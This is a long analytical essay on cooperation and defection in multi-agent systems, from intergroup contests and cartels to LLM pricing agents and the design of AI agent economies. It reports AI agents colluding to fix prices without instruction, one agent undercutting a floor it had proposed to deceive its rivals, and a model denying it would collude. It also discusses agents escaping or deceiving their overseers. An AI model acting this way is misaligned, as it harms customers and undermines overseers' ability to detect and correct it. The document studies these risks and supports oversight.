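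Identical agents can also avoid overloading the resource if they choose independently. When capacity was above about half the number of agents, diverse models that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When capacity was lower, identical agents that each decided by an independent coin toss did best, and identical agents that learned did worst because they made similar choices. However, the coin tossers had an advantage because Johnson set their chance of trying to use the resource to match its capacity, which the other agents never knew.

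These models were tiny and only predicted the next number in a sequence, while a separate program turned the predictions into actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar failures in modern agents. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate, they flooded it with repeated requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's payoff. The uniform behaviour in that case was defection, so adding defectors would not have helped.

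Anthropic also tested whether groups would listen to a member who knew something the others didn't. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. An agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. The groups would have gained from more dissent, but an agent that disagrees to share what it knows is contributing to the group rather than defecting.

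Dissent is useful only if it is honest. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a rate the researchers varied. Decisions generally got worse as that source lied more often, though Mythos 5 was much better than older models at working out which sources to ignore.

### Generous bots among people

Agents that cooperate more than people do might also cause trouble in mixed groups. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, tested this with 675 people and bots running GPT-4o. One player, the selector, could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates, who would receive triple the amount. Each candidate decided how much of the 30 points to return if chosen. The selector could question both candidates first.

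The bots returned 19 points on average and the people about 11. In the first study, participants didn't know that any of the candidates were bots. Selectors could have earned more by favouring the bots, whose messages were more than twice as long as people's, but they chose people and bots about equally often. They missed the better option in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent in groups without bots. By the last round, they expected people to return about 4 points more than people actually returned, apparently because they had attributed the bots' generosity to candidates in general.

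Selectors chose less well with bots in the group, but half the candidates were unusually generous. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that a selector who invested got back about 15 points with bots and 12 without. The generosity of the human candidates didn't change noticeably. These results therefore don't imply that the bots should have been more selfish.

In the second study, some groups saw labels showing which candidates were bots. Selectors avoided the bots at first, but came to prefer them after learning how much the bots returned. The labels made selectors' expectations more accurate, though selectors still underestimated the bots. These results support telling people when they are dealing with a bot. They offer no evidence for making bots cooperate less, because Jiang and colleagues did not test less generous bots.

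## When cooperation inside a group harms everyone else

In most of the games described so far, contributing could waste effort but harmed nobody. But people also cooperate to take something from others. A soldier who deserts lets down his own side and makes the other side safer. He and a firm that breaks a price-fixing agreement both defect within a small group, but may still make the wider population better off.

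### Two teams and a prize

Suppose two teams of three compete for a prize of 12. Each player can contribute nothing or pay 1 toward her team's effort. If the teams have the same number of contributors, they split the prize equally. Each extra contributor moves 2 of the prize from the other team to her own, and teammates share their winnings equally.

A player who contributes therefore gives up 1 and gets back 0.67, so she loses 0.33. Her team gains 1 overall and the other team loses 2. The six players together lose 1, because the contribution only changes who gets the prize.

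| Payoff to each member of a team | Nobody on the other team contributes | Everyone on the other team contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on her own team contributes | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone on her own team contributes | 3 | 1 |

Each team does better by contributing, whatever the other does, so the teams face a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. If all six players contribute, each team still gets 6, as it would have if nobody had contributed, and the players have wasted 6 between them.

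If one of the six then stops contributing, her payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Her two teammates drop to 0.33 each, and her three rivals rise to 1.67 each, so the total goes up from 6 to 7. She is free-riding on her teammates, but all six players would be better off if none of them contributed.

A team could prevent free-riding with a fine slightly above 0.33, which would make contributing the better choice for each member. If both teams imposed this fine, everyone would contribute and earn 1 instead of 2.

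### Experiments with rival teams

Psychologists call a contest with this structure an intergroup prisoner's dilemma. For *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein (2000) recruited 120 students in Jerusalem and formed 20 pairs of three-person teams. Each pair of teams played 60 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Teammates could talk to each other before every round in half of the pairs, while nobody could talk in the rest.

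Players contributed 25 per cent of the time without discussion and 63 per cent with it. In the contest for a prize of 12, contributing at those rates would waste 1.5 and 3.8 respectively. Talking to teammates is one of the most reliable ways to reduce free-riding in a single group, but here it made the conflict more wasteful.

The averages hide large differences between the teams that could talk. In four of the ten pairs, both teams eventually stopped contributing. In three pairs, nearly everyone ended up contributing, and the other three stayed in between.

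Goren and Bornstein distinguish two ways to reach peace. Individual players can learn that contributing isn't worthwhile and start to free-ride, or a whole team can hold back if the other team does too. Free-riding was more dependable, since results varied much less among the teams that couldn't talk. But the best outcomes came when both teams held back, so even in a contest that rewards only the winner, free-riding is only the second-best way to avoid waste.

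Punishment inside the teams makes matters worse. In the usual model of a contest, a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending, and each member of the winning team receives a prize of V. A selfish member spends more only while another unit of spending raises the team's chance of winning by more than 1/V. Two equal teams therefore each spend V/4 in total, however many members they have. The option to punish teammates shouldn't change this, because selfish players wouldn't pay to punish anyone.

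In *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) found that individuals spent more than the theory predicts, groups spent substantially more than individuals, and groups whose members could punish each other spent even more. In a contest between equal teams, this extra spending adds to what players lose through punishment, whereas in a public goods game the extra contributions at least partly make up for that loss.

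These experiments may make people look more hostile than they are, because the only way to help one's team was to hurt the other. In a later version of the game, players could pay money into either of two pools. Both pools helped the player's own team, but one also harmed the other team. They contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool.

This choice also changes whether free-riding is useful. Suppose contributing 1 to a harmless pool gives each team member 0.67 and takes nothing from the rivals. If all six players contribute, they earn 3 each instead of 2, and anyone who free-rides lowers the total.

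Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) likewise found that people cooperate less with their own group when doing so hurts another (*Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*). In experiments by Weisel and Zultan, people cooperated more with their own group when another group threatened it, but a chance to harm the other group was not enough on its own. The threat had to seem aimed at the group as a whole, not at its members separately. If that holds outside the laboratory, free-riders will be scarcest when each side believes the other is about to attack, which is when free-riding could prevent the most waste.

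### Cartels and the first firm to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or divide up a market. A member defects by secretly selling for less.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a simulated market that can show who gains from such a defection. Four firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. If each firm sets the price that is best for itself, given what the others charge, they all charge 1.33. Their combined profit is highest when they all charge 2.05. The table uses Lee's demand formula to calculate what happens when one firm cuts its price to 1.50, and when all four charge the competitive price of 1.33. The customers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

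| Gain per 100 potential customers | All charge 2.05 | One firm cuts to 1.50 | All charge 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm to cut its price | 20 | 34 | 8 |
| Other three firms together | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Customers | 36 | 60 | 102 |
| Total | 116 | 117 | 135 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The first price cut mostly transfers money from the three loyal firms to the defector and the customers. The loyal firms lose everything the cartel had added to their profits, but the combined total for firms and customers barely changes. That total rises by about 16 per cent only if the other firms cut their prices too, and by then the defector earns less than half of what it earned in the cartel. A firm that expects this response may never defect, so a cartel can survive even though each member could make more money by undercutting the rest.

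Competition authorities therefore give cartel members another reason to defect. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to report the cartel and hand over evidence avoids the fine that the others pay.

Suppose that belonging to the cartel earns each of the four firms an extra 12 a year, as in the table, and that the fine is 100. Over the next year, a firm that stays silent gains 12 but loses 100 if the cartel is exposed. A firm that confesses first gives up the 12 and avoids the fine. Silence is therefore better if the risk of exposure that year is below 12 per cent.

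If investigators have a 5 per cent chance of finding the cartel on their own, no firm has a reason to confess. But if each firm thinks there is also a 3 per cent chance that any given partner will report the cartel, a firm with three partners faces a risk of exposure of about 13 per cent, and it becomes better to confess. The programme works by making a little distrust spread among the firms. Full immunity usually goes only to the first firm to confess, because if later ones could have it too, each could safely wait until another had confessed.

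Nathan Miller studied 20 years of US cartel prosecutions in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). In 1993, during that period, the government made its leniency programme much more generous. Miller estimated that leniency cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 per cent and raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so these figures depend on a model that infers them from how discoveries rose and fell after the change.

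Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues found that leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but made the surviving ones more stable. When whistleblowers received a reward as well as immunity, prices fell to the competitive level.

### Pricing programs that never made an agreement

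A manager can report a cartel only if she knows she is in one, but pricing software may produce cartel-like prices without any agreement.

Much of the current research on this goes back to a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They let programs set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps estimates of how much each price will earn in each situation. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one program undercut the other, the other responded with lower prices, and this punishment faded over several rounds.

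Economists have doubted whether this would happen in practice. Q-learning needs a long and expensive training period, and competitors can easily exploit the resulting programs. Lee also cites studies in which high prices arose because the programs had experimented too little. A program that has rarely tried a low price may keep its price high because it has not learned that undercutting is profitable, rather than because it has learned that competitors would retaliate.

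Language models don't need to be trained for each market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a two-firm version of the same market. The agents' instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and could leave written plans for itself.

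The competitive price in this market is 1.47, and the price that maximizes the firms' joint profit is 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, though small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the size of the gap. Prices were lower when the instructions encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting usually sells more, but still averaged about 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Its average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the joint optimum.

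To test whether fear of retaliation played a part, the researchers rewound the GPT-4 games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, since a model's stated reasons may not have caused its choice.

A firm's owner might not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

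### Undercutting without breaking the cartel

In Lee's version of the experiment, four firms run by different models competed for 200 rounds. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies and kept reasoning to a minimum. The profit score below is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 100 if they earn what a perfect cartel would. The customers' score is 0 if they fare as they would under a perfect cartel and 100 if they fare as they would under competition.

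| Models running the four firms | Average price | Profit score | Customers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79 | 21 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72 | −19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24 | 76 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15 | −11 |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73 | 32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 94 |

The GPT firms made little money because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed. Low profits in a market therefore don't prove that its customers are doing well.

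Something similar happened in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini firms. All four firms started at a price of 3.00 and kept it there, earning less than half the competitive profit. According to the demand formula, about 93 per cent of potential customers buy nothing at that price. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. If one firm had cut its price to 1.50, its profit per 100 potential customers would have risen from about 3 to 44. Customers would have gained about 52, and the other three firms would have lost about 3 each.

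Other defections helped customers much less. When two DeepSeek firms competed with two Gemini firms, the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini firms 1.85. This small price difference gave DeepSeek a profit score of 87 and Gemini only 59. The price difference lasted because the Gemini firms seldom retaliated. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini firm that had been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time.

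The DeepSeek firms were free-riding on the high price without bringing it down. They depended on Gemini to keep charging more, so they had no reason to start a real price war. Customers in this mixed market did better than those who faced four Gemini firms, but much worse than those who faced four DeepSeek firms. Fish and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions. The agent that charged less earned more, and both charged more than the competitive price.

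Customers did best when each firm used a different model, and half of those runs ended near the competitive price. But the reduction in collusion from mixing all four models was statistically significant in only some of Lee's tests, and several two-model markets were as collusive as those with one model. Lee's experiment and that of Fish and colleagues both used simple markets with no new competitors, so they don't show how long high prices would last if other firms could enter.

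Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee reports that in a 2026 experiment with pairs of language-model firms, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the firms' instructions did not. As background to such experiments, *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a case in which firms colluded by specializing in different products. A regulator who watched only for matching prices could miss this kind of collusion.

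### Price agreements between AI vending machines

The agents in those experiments could signal to each other only through their prices or output. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Each agent's score is the money it has at the end of a simulated year.

Several models have used email to fix prices. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that the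 model behaved honestly more out of fear of the consequences than out of ethics.

A seller can profit by staying out of a cartel. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won its round of the Arena simply by charging less. GPT-5.5 didn't have to deceive anyone to give customers a better price, unlike a firm that makes an agreement and breaks it.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks that the agents bought for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin to win customers from rivals who were keeping the agreement, and at that point its customers had saved one cent a bottle.

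Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Sol came first after undercutting the price floor it had proposed, but a single round can't show whether that tactic caused its lead. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 a winning balance of $11,182, but TechFeed reports this figure as its average when it ran a business alone.)

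These results show that current models can form cartels and cheat on them without anyone telling them to, but they are a poor guide to how often the models would do so in a real business. The score counts only money, and a model that believes no real people are involved may find price-fixing easier to justify. The score also leaves out customers, so it can't measure how much they gained when an agreement collapsed.

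### Evidence from real markets

The most informative evidence from actual shops comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee, Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If margins had risen only because the software predicted demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too. The pattern fits the idea that each program had learned not to undercut the other.

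Other studies are harder to interpret. Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some can update theirs faster than others. This can happen without collusion, because a slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will immediately respond. Adams and colleagues, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster, but firms that were already gaining market power may have been more likely to buy the software.

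None of these studies shows language models colluding in a real market, but companies have begun to use such models for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

Competition law will have difficulty with such cases because it generally requires an agreement. A further problem is that, in Lee's results, the firm whose model kept the price high earned less than the firms pricing just below it, so a regulator would suspect different firms depending on whether it looked for who led the price up or who profited.

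### Why these cases need no stable mix

In the contest between two teams, the total payoff is 12 minus the number of contributors, so it is highest when nobody contributes. Selfish players also end up there, because each gains by not contributing. In the cartel market, the total is higher when all four firms abandon the high price than when only one does. Non-producing yeast do good only if producers survive, but the rival players and the customers don't need anyone to keep fighting or fixing prices.

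A mixture of cooperators and defectors can still be best if the group also produces something valuable. Suppose that in the earlier 6-3-1-0 game, outsiders lose 2 for each cooperator when two cooperators meet. After subtracting this harm, the average payoff per player is 1 under full cooperation, 0 under full defection, and about 2 when 58 per cent of the population cooperates. A cartel whose members also shared safety research might be such a case. But it would be better still to end the price-fixing and keep the research, just as the players with two pools could help their own team without hurting the other.

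Breaking an agreement doesn't always help outsiders. For example, fishing crews might agree to limit their catches so the stock can recover. A crew that exceeds its limit may make fish cheaper this week, but if other crews do the same, the crews and their customers will have fewer fish later.

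## How much defection an AI agent system should allow

How much defection a system of AI agents should allow depends on the kind of defection, which can range from harmless idleness to escaping human control. Designers don't need to suppress agents that decline to add to a glut or join a cartel. Agents that exploit each other usually do some harm, but tolerating a little exploitation makes sense where preventing it would do more harm. Designers should aim for no agents that deceive or escape the people overseeing them, since even one might cause irreversible harm.

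### What designers could aim for

One aim is to build agents that cooperate as much as possible. A Google DeepMind paper, *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), calls for AI that takes part in cooperation instead of treating the world as a fixed source of feedback. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules and payments can't secure the best outcome alone, so developers should build agents that care about others. They model such an agent as maximizing

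V = u + λW

where u is the agent's own payoff, W is the total payoff of all agents, and λ is the weight the agent gives to that total. A selfish agent has λ = 0.

Their main argument is that a contract can depend only on things someone can check. In one experiment, pairs of language-model agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent also privately chose how hard to work. When software enforced their contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time but scored only about 40 per cent for efficiency, because the contracts couldn't cover hidden effort. Agents told to maximize the group's total scored nearly 100 per cent, even without a contract.

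These results apply only where more cooperation always helps. Huang and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if each act of cooperation raises the total payoff. They note that altruism can do harm in congestion games, where the best route depends on how many others take it.

Aiming for the most cooperation can also lower welfare. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, modelled a network in which ordinary agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and copy the successful ones, while bots occupy some of the places. Even inactive bots promote cooperation by keeping some cooperators and defectors apart, though too many stop cooperators from clustering. In the main example, where each agent has four neighbours, putting inactive bots in 45 per cent of the places raises cooperation among ordinary agents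 from about 42 to 56 per cent, by the paper's formula. But those agents then have fewer partners to gain from, and a rough calculation suggests that their average payoff falls by about a quarter. Bots that reward cooperators avoid this problem.

A second aim is to maximize welfare after subtracting the cost of suppressing defection. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that a mediator, such as the platform where agents meet, should steer the people who design agents towards higher total welfare. In their example, two parties choose agents to bargain over a contract, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without a mediator, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and they earn 3.90 each.

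Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest of any combination, including the one where both use better models, but it leaves the second party with 3.85, slightly less than before. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can do more harm than good, and want research on when it is worthwhile. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, take a similar view of the rules in their SWARM framework and recommend adjusting them to balance safety against welfare.

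How much enforcement is worthwhile depends on the value of the cooperation it produces. In *When Transparency Backfires*, leaders' fines went to nobody, so each 1-point fine had to raise contributions enough to make up for the lost point. That took at least 2 extra points if the common pot grew by half, but only 0.4 if it grew to 3.5 times its size. Leaders running Claude Haiku 5.5 were seldom offered bribes, but they set their fines so badly that they eroded the gains from cooperation.

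The remaining approach is to build markets and institutions that work even if some agents defect. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, notes that a platform's operator may have little control over the goals of agents that other companies built. The operator can still change how those agents interact, so that selfish ones gain by cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* doesn't assume that traits such as altruism or obedience to norms are always desirable, because their effects depend on an agent's other traits and the setting it operates in.

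Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose the most detailed set of institutions. Agents would trade in a controlled market with verified identities, reputations, taxes on harm to others, and deposits that they lose if they behave maliciously. The proposal tolerates less defection than these institutions alone might suggest, because they are there in case other safeguards fail. Tomašev and colleagues also want every agent to be individually aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, and want authorized overseers to be able to stop it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that the strictness of such markets will vary, and that high-risk sectors may test agents in a sealed environment first.

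### Four behaviours that people call defection

Suppose a group of agents shares a database, and each is expected to add summaries of what it finds. Once the database has good summaries, near-copies make searches slower and less accurate. An agent that stops adding near-copies helps the group, even if it breaks a rule that everyone must contribute.

The designer would do better to change the rule than to ignore such rule-breaking. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents to add data, with a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low one for something new. An agent that held back data would then no longer be defecting. They warn that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to depend on the task.

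An agent that refuses to join harmful cooperation needs protection as well as tolerance, because its partners may punish it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that methods for sustaining cooperation could also help agents collude. For example, software that fines a seller for failing to deliver could be used to fine one for undercutting a cartel. A designer should therefore block collusive agreements and protect agents that refuse or report them. An agent may be wrong about which agreements are harmful, though, as with the limits on fishing, so letting agents refuse and report is safer than letting them sabotage any agreement they dislike.

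A bad remedy for exploitation can do more harm than the exploitation itself. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 language-model agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen added programmed cheats in stages, until 16 of the 34 participants were cheats. The table gives the average honest agent's earnings over 50 rounds.

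| System | No cheats | 16 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 318 | 283 |
| A mediator can carry out trades | 359 | 407 |
| Software warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 |
| Agents can sign contracts | 271 | 287 |
| Agents can file complaints | 206 | 189 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 |

When agents could only send messages, honest ones lost only 11 per cent when nearly half the market was cheating, probably because they could remember who had cheated them. Systems for complaints and private punishment left honest agents much worse off than that, even before any cheats arrived. Ng and Shen suggest that agents were reluctant to use these systems, but an unused system couldn't have lowered earnings from the start. Perhaps the agents punished each other, or the extra options distracted them from trading.

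Under the mediator, earnings rose as cheats joined, but this isn't good evidence that cheats help. There was no comparison run without cheats, and honest agents may have learned to trade better. Each system also ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The case for tolerating defection is weakest when agents deceive or escape their human overseers. Anyone who tolerates some exploitation must be able to see the defectors, measure the harm and tighten the rules if necessary. An agent that hides what it is doing, or prevents people from stopping it, takes away that ability. The possible benefits of defectors also don't depend on deceiving anyone in charge, since an agent can hold back from wasteful work or refuse to join a cartel while its overseers watch.

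### Calculating a tolerable rate

For exploitation, a designer can apply Becker's rule for deciding how much enforcement is worthwhile. Suppose that a share *d* of 1,000 agents defect and each defector does harm *h*. Suppose also that holding defection down to *d* costs k/d, so that halving the rate doubles the cost. The total loss is

L(d) = 1000hd + k/d

The loss is smallest when its slope is zero, which happens when 1000h = k/d². The best rate is therefore

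d = √(k / 1000h)

If k = 1 and h = 10, the best rate is 1 per cent, or ten defectors:

| Defection rate | Harm | Suppression cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2% | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

If each defector does harm of 10,000 instead, the best rate is about 0.03 per cent, or less than one defector on average among 1,000 agents. Because of the square root, making defectors a thousand times as harmful cuts the best rate by a factor of only about 32.

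Designers will often be unsure how harmful a defector is. If harms of 10 and 10,000 seem equally likely, the expected harm is 5,005 and the best rate is about 0.045 per cent. That is much closer to the best rate for a harm of 10,000 than to the 1 per cent for a harm of 10, so uncertainty about the harm is a reason to be strict.

The formula never gives zero as the best defection rate, because it assumes that removing the last defector would be infinitely expensive. But a designer can sometimes make a kind of defection impossible for a fixed cost, for example by not giving agents access to a tool. The total loss at the best rate is 2√(1000hk), which is 200 when h = 10 and about 6,300 when h = 10,000, so spending 1,000 to rule out the defection would be worthwhile only in the second case.

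### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes that each defector does a fixed amount of harm, whatever the others do. This is false if agents copy defectors. Suppose each defector leads *r* others to defect, each of whom leads *r* more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, each original defector results in 1/(1 − *r*) defectors, counting itself, or four when *r* = 0.75.

In the example with h = 10, the best rate of original defectors is then 0.5 per cent, half the previous rate. Copying raises total defection to 2 per cent, and the total loss doubles to 400. If *r* is 1 or more, defection keeps spreading until there are no agents left to influence, so tolerating even a few defectors may be unsafe. *r* seems to have been at least 1 in Vaid's networks, since a single cheat led dozens of other agents to cheat.

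Good behaviour can spread too. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a team version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that a single aligned agent could lead untrained agents to cooperate just by talking to them. A designer may therefore be able to lower *r* by adding cooperators as well as by removing defectors.

Clustering also weakens the protection that comes from giving the same task to several agents, which *AgentCity* (2026) proposes so that one defector can't corrupt the result. With five agents, at least three would have to collude. If 1 per cent of agents are defectors and they are spread at random, the chance of getting three or more in a group of five is about 1 in 100,000. But if all five run the same model and defect in the same situations, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. *AgentCity* assumes in its calculations that each agent decides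 independently whether to collude, which is risky when many agents are copies of one another.

Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty. Suppose a designer tolerates ten defectors, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per day of causing permanent damage. The chance that at least one causes such damage within a year is about 31 per cent. With one defector it is still nearly 4 per cent. The designer can respond to a month of bad trades by tightening the rules, but that won't restore the only copy of something an agent has destroyed or bring back an agent that has escaped from the system. For such behaviour, it makes more sense to set an acceptable probability of disaster and restrict what agents can do until the risk is below it than to balance average harm against average cost.

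### False accusations

Suppressing defection also harms agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are defectors, and an audit detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other agents. It catches 9 defectors and flags about 10 innocent agents, so a flagged agent is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

Suppose the system suspends every flagged agent. If each defector would have done harm of 10, the audit prevents harm of 90. If suspending an innocent agent also does harm of 10, the false alarms do harm of 99, so the audit does more harm than good even if it is free to run. If each defector would have done harm of 10,000, the audit prevents harm of 90,000, and the harm from false alarms hardly matters.

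A second check can clear most of the innocent agents. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, auditing the 19 flagged agents again leaves about 8 defectors and, on average, 0.1 innocent agents still flagged. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an honest agent flagged for unusual work the first time may well be flagged for it again.

Designers can also reduce the harm from mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues recommend procedures for safely restarting an agent if an investigation finds that stopping it was unnecessary. A short pause harms an innocent agent much less than expulsion does, so a system can reasonably pause agents on weak evidence where the stakes are high, but require better evidence before expelling them.

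Publishing everyone's record isn't a reliable alternative to audits. In *When Transparency Backfires*, one agent in some groups always free-rode and offered the leader a small payment. Showing all members the contributions, payments and fines significantly lowered the group's earnings. Perhaps the other members contributed less once they saw the free-rider was going unpunished.

### Contracts and mediators

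A system has less need to accuse anyone if agents gain nothing by exploiting others. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to achieve this. They used six language-model agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played four social dilemmas in every combination and were told to maximize their own points.

One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the partner does.

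A mediator can get the same result without payments. Each player can let the mediator choose for them. If both do, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Two players who delegate earn 2 each, but a player who backs out earns at most 1 because the mediator then defects against them.

In *CoopEval*, the agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. *CoopEval* also tested repeated play with the same partner, and two reputation systems in which agents met new partners each round. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the models that earned more became more common.

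| Rule | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any rule, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, but it favoured models that cooperated once there was repeated play, mediators or contracts. At least in these games, selfish agents can therefore sustain nearly full cooperation without defectors always present to keep them alert.

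The averages don't show how much results differed between models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. A contract can raise total welfare even if its terms let one agent take advantage of another.

Contracts also did much worse in Ng and Shen's market, where honest agents earned slightly less with them than with messages alone. Traders had to propose, review and sign each contract separately. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts, and broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. Each trader could use the mediator with a single action and without a fee. Mediators did well in both studies, but contracts did well only when agents could settle a simple choice with one agreement.

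No mixture of cooperators and defectors could earn more than full cooperation in any of the four games in *CoopEval*, so the results can't show whether some defection would be useful elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation in simple, well-known games may give false reassurance. Models have probably seen such games in training and may behave differently in a real business.

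### Substitutes for real defectors

Where defectors would bring a benefit, designers can often get it in another way:

| Possible benefit of defectors | Substitute | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Less duplicated work | Assigned roles | The system fails if an assigned agent does |
| Less overproduction | Fees or caps on surplus contributions | The value of a contribution can be hard to measure |
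| A reserve for emergencies | Spare capacity | Copies of one model may all fail together |
| A reason to stay vigilant | Test agents that imitate cheating | Other agents may recognize or copy them |
| Resistance to harmful agreements | Protected dissent | Agents can make false reports |

Assigning roles is usually better than hoping that the right number of agents will defect. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two firms' agents must use the same message format but prefer different ones. If the formats match, the firm that gets its preferred format gains 5 and the other gains 3. If they don't match, each firm loses 2. When the firms choose independently and at random, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, their expected total is only about 1.8 because their varied choices often fail to match. If a platform instead tosses a coin and tells both which format to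 use, the total is 8 and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

Limits on overproduction work similarly to the fee for redundant data. Agents can flood a system with requests when each one costs them almost nothing, so Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction. This would help if a designer can't tell which requests are wasteful, but it would also tax the useful ones.

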